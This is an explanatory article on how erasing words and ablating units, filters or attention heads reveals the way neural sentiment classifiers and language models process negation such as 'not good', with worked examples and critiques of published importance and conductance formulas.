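# Ablation and Input Erasure for Studying Sentiment and Negation in Neural Language Models

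## What removing a word or a unit can show about "not good"

Input erasure and ablation are two methods for finding out what a neural network relies on when it makes a prediction. In input erasure, an experimenter removes or blanks a word of the input, reruns the network and measures how much the prediction changes. In ablation, the experimenter keeps the text the same, switches off an internal part of the network and compares the predictions before and after. Negation is a convenient subject for both methods because a phrase like "not good" has only two words and a clear meaning.

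### The task and the treebank

Many of these experiments use sentiment classifiers, which predict whether a text expresses a positive or a negative judgement, sometimes on a finer scale. Much of the evidence lies in sentiment words, which carry a judgement by themselves ("good", "dreadful"), and a program can classify a long review quite well from a few strong ones. Single sentences are harder. Accuracy in labelling them positive or negative had not passed 80% for several years when *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced a dataset built for the problem.

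That dataset is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). Its makers took movie-review excerpts from Rotten Tomatoes, used a parser to split each sentence into nested phrases, and paid three crowd workers to judge each phrase. The 11,855 sentences gave 215,154 phrases. The workers saw phrases in random order and moved a slider with 25 positions, which started at neutral. Most workers used only five of the positions, so the standard labels have five classes, from very negative to very positive. A common two-class version drops the neutral sentences and keeps 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for tuning and 1,821 for testing.

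SST is useful for studying negation because it labels phrases as well as whole sentences. If it labeled only whole sentences, a classifier could get a sentence containing "isn't a bad film" right because of some other word, and nobody would know. Human annotators scored the phrase and the word "bad" separately.

### Why negation is hard

A negator is a word such as "not", "never" or "n't" that reverses or weakens what it applies to. It has little sentiment of its own. For example, "not here" and "not at home" stayed neutral in the movie-review classifier of *Linguistically Regularized LSTMs for Sentiment Classification* (2016). A classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word cannot correctly handle both "not good" and "not bad". To make "not good" negative, it must give "not" a large negative weight, which makes "not bad" more negative than "bad".

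Older systems handled negation with simple rules, such as reversing the sign of the sentiment score or shifting the score by a fixed amount towards the opposite pole. Neither rule fits human judgements well. For *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowd workers pick the most positive and the most negative of four terms at a time, then converted the choices into scores between −1 and 1. "Good" scored 0.556 and "never good" −0.542, which is close to a simple sign reversal. But "easy" fell from 0.598 to only −0.112 with "never", and "better" rose from 0.486 to 0.666 in "never better". On average, "not" lowered the scores of positive words by 0.959 and raised those of negative words by 0.735.

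Negation is therefore asymmetric. Socher and colleagues make the same point with "The movie was not terrible", which implies that the movie is better than a terrible one but not that it is good. A classifier that labels "not terrible" as mildly negative may well be right.

Knowing how positive or negative a phrase is isn't enough to predict how "not" will change it. In *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014) collected 2,261 pairs of a negator and the phrase it applies to from SST and tried to predict the human sentiment score of each combination. On a scale from 0 to 1, reversing the sign of the phrase's score gave an average error of 0.148, and shifting the score by a fixed amount gave 0.145, compared with 0.280 for random guessing. Using a separate shift for each negator, and for positive and negative phrases, reduced the error to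 0.139. A neural network that also represented the words of the phrase reduced it to 0.110.

Models have differed widely on this test. Socher and colleagues (2013) tested models on 21 positive sentences and their negations. A classifier based on counts of words and word pairs reversed its prediction in 19.0% of cases, and their own network did so in 71.4%. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, gave "this movie was not bad" to two classifiers. DistilBERT, a pre-trained transformer, predicted positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch predicted negative with 97.6%. Large pre-trained models can still fail, however. When Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, negated questions put to recent large language models, the models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases. *Benchmarking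 LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether the negation is a prefix or the word "not".

### The parts that an experimenter can remove

Input words are the easiest part to remove. A network turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, before it computes anything else. The experimenter can delete the word from the text, or keep its position and overwrite its vector.

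A hidden unit is one number computed inside the network. Recurrent networks, including the LSTM (long short-term memory network), process a text one word at a time and update a vector of hidden units at each step, so the state after "not" can change how the network processes "good". The corresponding part of a convolutional text model is a filter, a pattern of weights that slides along the sentence and scores each short word sequence. A filter must be at least two words wide before it can respond to "not good" as a phrase.

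Attention heads are part of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text and updates these vectors layer by layer. An attention head copies information from earlier words to the current position. It gives each available word a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and adds a weighted mixture of the words' contents to the current vector. In BERT-type models, heads can also use later words. At the position of "good", a head could add the information that "not" came just before.

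MLP neurons are the hidden units of a transformer layer's multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. A neuron computes one number from the vector at its position, then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the vector. A neuron at "good" can therefore respond to the negation only if an attention head has first moved information about "not" to that position.

A vector of several hundred numbers is a point in a space with several hundred dimensions. Positive and negative texts may separate along a line in that space, called a sentiment direction. This line is not a component of the model and may not match any single unit. To remove the direction without changing anything at right angles to it, the experimenter subtracts from each vector *x* its projection onto the line, leaving *x* − (*x*·*d*)*d*, where *d* is a vector of length 1 that points along the line.

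### With the part, minus without it

All of these use the same measurement, the model's score with the part in place minus its score without it. When the part is a word, this difference is the word's leave-one-out score. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identified 26 explanation methods that simulate removing input features. Its shorter companion, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), describes each method by how it removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it scores, and how it summarises the results.

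The probability of a label, the obvious score, flattens out near 0 and 1, so a large internal change may barely move a confident prediction. Some experiments use the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) reports its relative change. Other experiments use the logit, the raw score the model computes for an answer before converting scores into probabilities. When two answers compete, the natural measure is the logit difference, one answer's logit minus the other's. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) makes such a comparison, checking whether the answer that was wrong without the negation gets the higher logit on a negated prompt.

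The result also depends on what "without" a word or unit means. Deleting a word shortens the sentence and moves its neighbours together. The word can instead be replaced, and *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) lists a vector of zeros, an unknown-word symbol and the average over the training data as possible replacements. For a part inside the model, zero ablation replaces its output with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. These two methods can give different results. If a unit normally stays close to 5 whatever the text, setting it to 0 may disrupt the computations that follow, while setting it to its mean changes almost nothing. Activation patching inserts the value that the part takes on a matched input. For example, an experimenter might run the model on "very good", record the output of one attention head,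 and put that output into the run on "not good". The comparison then isolates the effect of what the head does differently when "not" replaces "very".

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a classifier gives these logits for the positive label, with the negative label's logit fixed at 0:

| Input | Positive logit |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| "good" | +2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
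| "not good" | −1.5 |

The classifier classifies the phrase correctly. Removing "not" leaves "good", so the leave-one-out score for "not" is −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. Removing "good" leaves "not", so the score for "good" is −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0.

By this measure "good" is a negative word, because adding it to an input that already contains "not" lowers the logit. But the score of −1.0 is not the sentiment that the model attaches to "good". The two words' scores also do not add up to the effect of the whole phrase: they sum to −4.5, but the phrase moved the logit by only −1.5 from the empty input.

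The missing quantity is the interaction, the part of the phrase's effect that is not the sum of its words' separate effects. Writing *F* for the logit, Dhamdhere and colleagues define it for two words as

*F*("not good") − *F*("good") − *F*("not") + *F*(empty) = −1.5 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = −3.0.

Each leave-one-out score is the word's separate effect plus this interaction: −0.5 − 3.0 = −3.5 for "not", and 2 − 3.0 = −1.0 for "good". Adding the two scores counts the interaction twice, so the sum overshoots by 3.

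A model that only adds up word weights has no interaction. If its logit is a constant *b* plus a weight for each word present, *n* for "not" and *g* for "good", the formula gives (*b* + *n* + *g*) − (*b* + *g*) − (*b* + *n*) + *b* = 0, whatever the weights. With the separate effects above, such a model would put "not good" at +1.5. Negation should therefore show up as an interaction between the negator and the sentiment word, and Dhamdhere and colleagues even write that a network without a detectable interaction of this kind "needs fixing".

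The result depends on whether the score is a logit or a probability. The additive model's four logits of 0, 2, −0.5 and 1.5 convert to probabilities of 0.50, 0.88, 0.38 and 0.82, and the same formula then gives about +0.06 instead of zero. This small interaction comes from the conversion, not from negation. In a longer sentence, the interaction may also depend on which of the other words are present when the four scores are taken.

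### Responding, mattering and negating

Suppose an experimenter finds a hidden unit that seems related to "not". The experimenter could make at least three claims about the unit, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

To support the first claim, that the unit responds to a word, researchers record the unit's value on many texts and look for a pattern, often by collecting the inputs that produce the highest values. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, similarly plotted the internal vectors of SST classifiers and saw some dimensions change sign under negation. In the same plots, "not bad" lay closer to the negative words than to the positive ones, so the network had learned more than to reverse the sentiment of any negated word. But a plot cannot show that the later computation uses those dimensions. Shickel and Rashidi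 (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, also caution that groups of neurons, rather than single ones, carry the meaning in the higher layers, so studying an individual unit can miss it. And a response inside the model may not show in the output. The language models in *How Language Models Process Negation* did much worse on negated prompts than on affirmative ones, although a separate measure showed that they responded to the negation.

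The second claim is that the prediction depends on the unit. Ablation tests this directly. It does not show what the unit contributes, as three hypothetical units added to the invented classifier make clear:

| Network | "good" | "not" | "not good" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | +2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Without the unit that registers "good" | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Without the unit that registers "not" | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
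| Without the unit that combines them | +2 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 |

All three ablations change the prediction for "not good", and removing the unit that only detects "not" changes it most. All three also reduce the interaction to zero, because the network can't combine the two words once it has lost either one.

The third claim is that the unit carries out negation. Only the last row of the table fits this claim, because the words keep their separate effects and only the interaction disappears. If an experiment measures a drop in accuracy on negated sentences but does not test the same ablation on "good" and "not" separately, its results cannot be used to distinguish the last row from the other two. The patterns in real networks are less clear than those in the table. Several units may contribute to negation, so that removing any one of them shrinks the interaction only a little, or another part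 of the network may compensate for the loss.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) drew a different kind of evidence from the weights of a language model. The model's MLP layers multiply pairs of inputs, so the interactions between inputs can be read from the weights. In one layer, the paper found a feature that is active on negators and raises the scores of next words such as "good" and "nice". The feature turns on when two kinds of input occur together, one that marks a negator and one that by itself favours negative words such as "bad". Either input alone has little effect on the feature.

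## Erasing words in recurrent sentiment classifiers

Jiwei Li of Stanford University led two early studies of how recurrent networks handle sentiment words. The first, from 2015, examined trained networks with plots and gradients. The second, from 2016, removed words, vector dimensions and hidden units and measured how the prediction changed. Both studies used SST and a standard recurrent neural network (RNN), an LSTM, and a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions. These networks are now out of date, but researchers still compute leave-one-out scores for large language models in much the same way.

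### From gradients to erasure

In the 2015 study, Li and colleagues drew the vector that a network computes for a phrase as a row of 60 coloured bars, one for each dimension. Adding "a lot", "so much" or "incredibly" strengthened a few of the bars. Negation changed the signs of bars in a less clear pattern. On a two-dimensional map that places similar phrases close together, "not good" and "not nice" appeared among the negative words. The asymmetry already noted for "not bad" also appeared in longer sentences. Adding "but it is too long" to "I like the movie" moved the vector towards the negative region, whereas "I hate X but ..." stayed close to "I hate X".

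These plots don't show how much each word contributed to the label, so the authors used the gradient for that. They defined the saliency of a number *e* in a word's input vector as |∂*S*/∂*e*|, where *S* is the network's score for the correct label. A high saliency means a small change in *e* would change the score a lot.

On "I hate the movie", all three networks had high saliency at "hate", and the bidirectional LSTM had almost none anywhere else. The method failed on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The standard RNN correctly classified this sentence as very negative, but its saliency was concentrated in the second clause. In a simple case of input erasure, the authors removed the first clause, and the network confidently predicted positive. The very negative label therefore depended on the first clause, which had hardly any saliency.

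The authors suggested that a first derivative is too rough an approximation for a highly non-linear network. The tanh function in the standard RNN illustrates the problem. At an input of 3, tanh is 0.995 and its slope is about 0.01. Based on that slope, setting the input to 0 should lower the output by about 0.03. The actual drop is 0.995, because tanh(0) is 0.

Saliency is also an absolute value, so it cannot distinguish a word that supports the label from one that opposes it. In the 2016 study, Li and colleagues stopped using the gradient and removed whole words instead, because the gradient relies on the "overly strong assumption" that the score is a linear combination of the input features.

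### The importance formula and its sign

The procedure is short. Take a sentence whose correct label is known, and record the probability *P* that the network gives to that label. Erase one word, run the network again, and record the new probability *P*′. With *S* = −log *P* and *S*′ = −log *P*′, the paper defines the importance of the word as

*I* = (*S* − *S*′) / *S*,

averaged over all the test sentences that contain it.

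The printed formula has the wrong sign. If erasing a word harms the prediction, *P*′ is smaller than *P*, so *S*′ is larger than *S* and the formula gives a negative score. But words such as "masterpiece" have large positive scores in the paper's tables, and according to the text, a negative score means the prediction improved. Dropping the minus sign in front of the logarithm doesn't help, because that changes the sign of both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The tables fit the formula with the two terms swapped, (*S*′ − *S*)/*S*. Since *S*′ is at least 0, this version cannot fall below −1, and it has no upper limit. The paper's scores range from −0.93 to 104, whereas the printed formula could never exceed +1.

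This is a slip in the notation and does no damage to the results. Dividing by *S* is a more serious problem. The corrected score equals (log *P*′ / log *P*) − 1. When the network is nearly certain, log *P* is close to zero, and dividing by it makes even a modest change look enormous:

| *P* before | *P*′ after | Fall in probability | Fall in log-likelihood | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 50 |
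| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 9.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The probability falls by almost the same amount in the first two rows, and the log-likelihood falls twice as much in the second, yet the importance score is more than twenty times as large in the first. The bidirectional LSTM's score of 104 for "masterpiece" could come from a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.35. If the probability started at 0.60, it would have to fall to about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ to produce the same score.

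Averaging makes this worse for rare words. If a word occurs in four sentences with scores of 2, 2, 2 and 410, its average score is 104. A fall from 0.999 to 0.66 in one sentence is enough to produce the 410.

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) tested two other scales, the plain difference in probability and the plain difference in raw score, by erasing words from the bidirectional LSTM of the 2015 study. They then deleted up to three words per sentence in the order each method suggested and measured the change in accuracy, setting random deletion at 0 and the order based on probability differences at 100. For the words that most supported a correct prediction, the order based on raw scores reached 96 and the gradient only 35. For the words that most opposed the correct label in misclassified sentences, the figures were 50 and −18. Arras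 and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours erasure because it works by deleting words, but it still shows that the choice of scale matters a good deal for finding words that mislead the network. The comparison did not include the relative score of the 2016 study.

### Are LSTMs more sensitive to sentiment words?

On five-class sentence classification, the networks of the 2016 study reached accuracies of 0.453 (RNN), 0.501 (LSTM) and 0.526 (bidirectional LSTM). The authors reported the last figure as the best on this benchmark at the time. Strong sentiment words of both kinds topped the importance rankings. The bidirectional LSTM's first five were "masterpiece", "sweetest", "dreadful", "stillborn" and "pathetic". These are some of the scores:

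| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 104 | 32 | 3.3 |
| dreadful | 44 | 32 | 6.2 |
| wonderful | 9.5 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| worst | 7.7 | 4.7 | 0.97 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| love | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Li and colleagues concluded that the bidirectional LSTM is more sensitive to the deletion of sentiment words than the LSTM, and the LSTM more sensitive than the RNN. They attributed this to the LSTM's gates, which control how much information passes from one step to the next. A few words don't follow this order. "Hated" scores higher in the RNN than in the LSTM, and "love" scores slightly higher in the LSTM than in the bidirectional LSTM.

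The scores don't establish the conclusion, because a more confident network gets a higher score for the same fall in probability. For "wonderful", a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 would give the bidirectional LSTM its score of 9.5, while a larger fall, from 0.70 to about 0.54, would give the RNN its score of only 0.70. These probabilities are invented, and the real ones may well support the conclusion. But the paper reports neither the starting probabilities nor the plain differences, so the tables don't show how much of the gap between the networks comes from sensitivity and how much from confidence.

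Comparisons within a single sentence are safer. All the words of a sentence share the same *S*, so dividing by it rescales their scores equally and does not change their ranking. In plots of several individual sentences, importance was concentrated more clearly on the sentiment words in the LSTMs than in the RNN. An exclamation mark also received some importance in the LSTMs but not in the RNN. So the evidence that LSTMs have a sharper focus within a sentence is better than the evidence that they react more strongly overall.

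### Words whose removal improved the prediction

Some words had a negative score, meaning that the network gave the correct label a higher probability when the word was erased. In an error analysis of these words, the authors found four patterns. In the first, a sentiment word describes something in the film without judging it, like "happy" in "happy ending". In the second, the context reverses the word's sentiment, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where "bonehead" scored −0.82. The third covers irony and the irrealis (statements about what is not actually the case), as in the complaint "i should be enjoying this", where "enjoying" scored −0.81. The fourth is concession, as in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which has a negative label and where "revelatory" scored −0.90.

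A negative score does not prove that the classifier made a mistake, although these are plausible places for one. "Revelatory" does praise the film, so without it the sentence is more clearly negative, and even a perfect classifier should become more confident. The score also doesn't show whether the network misclassified the original sentence. An importance of −0.90 means that *S* shrank to a tenth. The probability of the correct label may have risen from 0.10 to 0.79, which would correct an error, or from 0.99 to 0.999.

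The five-class labels probably also produce negative scores that fit none of the four patterns. "A captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners" is labeled "positive", but "captivating" has a negative score in all three networks, probably because the word pushed the prediction up to "very positive", one class too high.

### How little this shows about "not"

The paper lists the 60 most important words for each network. None of the three lists includes "not", "n't", "never" or "no". The closest word is "nowhere", with a score of 1.2 in the RNN.

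The networks may still have used negation. Negators occur in sentences of every kind, and removing one hurts the prediction where it reverses the main judgement but helps where it points away from the label. The average combines these opposite effects. A word like "masterpiece" nearly always points the same way, so its effects rarely cancel out.

Negators are among the words whose removal helped. "Not" and "n't" fill four of the 48 places in the bidirectional LSTM's list, and "no" and "n't" fill six of the 50 in the RNN's. One of the sentences is "it's a good film – not a classic, but odd, entertaining and authentic", which has the label "very positive" and a score of −0.74 for "not". The score may mean that the network treated "not" as a negative word. But erasing "not" leaves "a classic", which is higher praise, so a network that handled the negation correctly would also have moved towards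 "very positive" and could have produced the same score.

In general, erasing one word at a time is not enough to show whether a classifier handles negation. For the invented "not good" classifier of the opening section, with "negative" as the correct label, the corrected formula gives "not" an importance of 9.6 and "good" an importance of 1.4. Suppose a second classifier has no negation and only adds up word weights, starting from +3 and giving −3.5 to "not" and −1 to "good", which makes "good" a mildly negative word. It has the same logits as the first classifier for the full phrase and for each phrase with one word missing, so it produces the same two scores. To tell the classifiers apart, an experimenter also has to remove both words together.

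Arras and colleagues found a related weakness using a toy task with a known answer. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, to add two numbers embedded in a sequence, and 50 more to subtract the second number from the first. On addition, the erasure scores matched the numbers almost perfectly, and 99.8% of the total score lay at the two relevant positions. On subtraction, only 25% of the total score lay at those positions, and the correlation with the second number was −0.69 when it should have been close to −1. They think this is probably because the networks had never been given a sequence with one of the numbers missing during training. Subtraction is closer to negation than addition is, because a number's contribution depends on what came before it.

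For real phrases, they instead used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the words by passing shares of it back through the layers. Across 213 phrases in which a negator turned a positive word negative, the negator's average share of the score for the negative label was +2.5, and the positive word's was −1.4. The positive word therefore still counts as evidence against the negative label, which leave-one-out scores do not show. The heatmaps also helped find errors. The network misclassified "it never fails to engage us", where "never" received no noticeable share, though it did in "never engages us". The authors suspected that the strong sentiment of "fails" had overshadowed "never".

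### Erasing vector dimensions and hidden units

The formula also applies to parts smaller than a word. In separate experiments, Li and colleagues trained small networks on eight word-level tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, recognising names, predicting how frequent a word is, and labelling single words from a sentiment lexicon. The networks received each word as a ready-made vector of 50 numbers from one of two standard collections, word2vec or GloVe. They set one of the 50 numbers to zero for every word and computed the importance of that dimension.

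With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. Removing it and retraining the network made dimension 26 dominant instead. Importance spread over most of the other dimensions only after both were removed. Both dimensions correlate with word frequency, with an *R*² of 0.55 for dimension 31 and 0.27 for dimension 26.

The networks largely did not need either dimension. Accuracy on the sentiment lexicon was 0.857 with all 50 dimensions, 0.818 without dimension 31 and 0.860 without both, and part-of-speech tagging went from 0.912 to 0.914. Only the frequency task became clearly worse, as its error rose from 0.349 to 0.413. A high importance score therefore shows that a particular trained network relies on a dimension, but a network trained without that dimension may get the same information elsewhere. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had a similar effect and made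 importance more even across the dimensions.

The study also zeroed the hidden units one at a time. In the higher layers the scores were lower and more evenly spread, so the final decision depended less on any single unit. This suggests that a single unit that handles "not" may be hard to find. The experiment could not have found one, however, because the sentiment task presented words one at a time, so "not" had nothing to negate.

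### The smallest set of words that changes the label

Erasing single words also misses cases where several words support the same label and any one of them is enough. For longer texts the authors asked a different question: what is the smallest set of words whose removal changes the prediction? If *e* is the text, *D* the set of removed words and *L* the predicted label, the task is to

minimise |*D*| subject to *L*(*e* − *D*) ≠ *L*(*e*).

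An exact answer requires trying every combination of words, and a review of 120 words has about 10³⁶ of them. The authors used reinforcement learning to train a second network to find approximate answers. This network uses the sentiment model's representation of each word to decide whether to keep or erase that word. The sentiment model stays fixed throughout.

The reward is 1/|*D*| if the label changes and 0 if it does not, so changing the label by erasing one word gives a reward of 1, and by erasing ten words 0.1. The authors subtract a penalty γ for each place within a sentence where the decisions switch between keeping and erasing. Erasing one word or two neighbouring words in the middle of a sentence reduces the reward by 2γ, while erasing two non-adjacent words there reduces it by 4γ. This favours whole phrases over scattered words. But if erasing "not" alone changes the label, the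 reward is 1 − 2γ, compared with ½ − 2γ for erasing "not good".

The texts came from about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, in which guests rated aspects of the hotel from 1 to 5. For each of four aspects (rooms, service, value and location), the researchers selected the 50,000 reviews in which the rating for that aspect differed most from the others. This made it harder for a model to predict, say, the rating for rooms from the general mood of the review. They trained a bidirectional LSTM and a memory network, a model that uses attention to pick out relevant words and sentences.

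The results are qualitative. In four sample reviews, the erased words were mostly in phrases about the aspect in question. The bidirectional LSTM needed more erasures than the memory network, and sometimes the erased passages concerned another aspect or the hotel as a whole. The authors took this as a sign that the memory network is the better model.

It had the higher accuracy, between 38% and 54% depending on the aspect, against 30% to 51% for the bidirectional LSTM. But an ordinary classifier based on word counts beat the bidirectional LSTM on all four aspects, so some of the LSTM's strange erasures may reflect a poor model. They may also reflect a poor search. The paper gives no average size for the erased sets and doesn't compare them with the results of an exhaustive search on short texts, so it doesn't verify that they are the smallest possible. The search also accepts any change of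 label, whether the rating moves from 5 to 4 or from 5 to 1.

Like a single score, a flipping set can show that the label depended on "not" but cannot show that the word reversed anything.

### Leave-one-out scores for large language models

Researchers now use the same measurement to find which parts of a long prompt affect a language model's answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, computed it for models with about 70 billion parameters. Their score is the log-probability of the model's response with the full context, minus its log-probability with one piece removed. The score is positive when the removal makes the response less likely, and it is not divided by the starting value, so it avoids both problems of the 2016 formula. Longer responses tend to produce larger differences. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which removes single components from the record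 of what an AI agent has done, therefore averages the difference over the words of the response.

Researchers now usually remove sentences or paragraphs instead of single words, largely to reduce computation. A context with 500 pieces needs 501 runs of the model. Liu and colleagues cut the computation by a factor of more than 300 in some settings by reusing earlier computations, using smaller models in place of the large one, and testing paragraphs before sentences. The last shortcut assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and the two had a correlation of 0.97 on a question-answering dataset. The assumption fails inside a phrase like "not good", as the invented example showed. Removing a whole sentence also removes the negator together with the words it negates, so the score doesn't measure the effect of "not" separately.

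Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, return to single tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model processes, and estimate the effect of removing each one. The number of model runs their algorithm needs depends on the error the user will accept, not on the length of the prompt. This guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", which roughly means that the higher-order terms in its response to weakening the tokens, including interactions between tokens, shrink quickly. Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, were consistent with this condition.

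The 2016 study used negative scores to look for errors, whereas *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets them to zero. Under the 2026 method, an answer counts as coming from the model's training if no piece of the context has a positive score. This can be wrong when two passages contain the same fact, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

In other work, leave-one-out scores have become the standard for judging faster methods. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on SST and on longer IMDB film reviews, then computed leave-one-out scores by blocking attention to one token at a time. On SST, these scores had a correlation of −0.05 with those from a gradient-based method and 0.52 with those from the best variant of LRP.

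Their results also give a reason not to treat leave-one-out as ground truth. They removed words one after another, starting with either the most or the least important, and measured the gap between the two results. A larger gap means a better ranking. On IMDB, the gap was 3.14 for the leave-one-out ranking and 6.75 for the best LRP variant, so a ranking based on removing words one at a time was a poor guide to the effect of removing several. The authors add that masking may give the model inputs unlike its training data.

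Current methods for highlighting important words can pick out negated phrases. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a gradient-based method places "never boring" in a positive review and "very little positive" in a negative one among the top 10% of tokens. But highlighting a phrase does not show how the model combined its words. *SPEX* (2025) looks for such combinations directly by masking many different sets of words, and can handle inputs of more than 1,000 words or other features. It relies on only a few of the possible combinations having a noticeable effect, and can fail otherwise.

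## Filters for "not good" and "not bad" in a convolutional classifier

Erasing words can show that a prediction depends on "not" and on "good", but not which part of the network combines them. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, looked for that part in a convolutional sentiment classifier by measuring how much each filter contributes to a prediction. They identified the filters that contribute most to the predictions for "not good" and "not bad", and concluded that the network has filters dedicated to negation.

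### The classifier

The design comes from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014). For each window of neighbouring words, a filter multiplies the numbers in the word vectors by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. Max pooling then keeps only the largest of these values, so each filter passes on a single number from its best-matching window, however long the sentence is. Kim's best version classified 88.1% of the two-class SST sentences correctly, the highest figure in his comparison.

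The variant that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied represents each word by 50 numbers. It has 64 filters for each of four window lengths, from three to six words, so max pooling produces 256 numbers. These feed a layer of ten neurons and then the output, which scores positive and negative sentiment separately.

### From integrated gradients to conductance

A filter's value does not show its effect on the prediction, because the value may raise a label's score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the later layers. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore built on integrated gradients, a method for scoring input features that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

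Integrated gradients avoids the near-zero gradients that made saliency fail in the tanh example. Instead of using only the gradient at the actual input *x*, the method averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to *x*. For text, the baseline can be a vector of zeros in place of every word. The score of the *i*-th input number is

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*xᵢ*) dα,

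where *F* is the network's output and the gradient is the one at the point *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′). These scores have a property called completeness: they add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

The chain rule extends the method to a hidden layer with units *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The input affects the output only through this layer, so

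∂*F*/∂*xᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* (∂*F*/∂*yⱼ*)(∂*yⱼ*/∂*xᵢ*).

Putting this sum into the integral splits the score of each input number into one part per hidden unit. The part that passes through unit *y* is the unit's conductance for that input number:

Cond*ᵢ*(*y*) = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*y*)(∂*y*/∂*xᵢ*) dα.

Adding these parts over all input numbers gives the unit's total conductance. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the total has a simpler form. Along the path, each input number changes at the rate *xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*, so the sum of (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*)(∂*y*/∂*xᵢ*) is just d*y*/dα, the rate at which the unit itself changes. Therefore

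Cond(*y*) = ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*y*)(d*y*/dα) dα.

One computes this by moving from the baseline to the sentence in small steps, multiplying each change in the unit's activation by the output's sensitivity to the unit at that point, and adding the products. Conductance also satisfies completeness, so the total conductances of all units in a layer sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has a single hidden unit. It computes *y* = 2*x* and then *z* = max(*y*, 1), with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. According to the paper, *z* has saturated at 1, so the gradient is 0 and the gradient times the unit's activation (its value) is also 0. But max(2, 1) is 2, the gradient there is 1, and the product is 2. The explanation fits *z* = min(*y*, 1) instead. With that function, *y* rises from 0 to 2 along the path and *z* rises with it until *y* reaches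 1. Up to this point the gradient is 1 and *y* has changed by 1; after it the gradient is 0. The conductance is therefore 1, which equals the change in the output. (It is also 1 for the printed function, whose output rises from 1 to 2.)

The paper compares conductance with three other measures: the activation, gradient times activation, and internal influence, which is the average gradient of the output with respect to the unit along the path. They give different results on three toy networks, each with a baseline of 0:

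| Network and input | Change in output | Activation | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* = 2*x*, *z* = min(*y*, 1), *x* = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *y* = *x*, *z* = max(*y* − 1, 0), *x* = 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| *y* = −*x*, *z* = *y*, *x* = 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The middle row changes the paper's example slightly. The paper sets *x* just below 1, where the gradient is 0 and gradient times activation makes no error.

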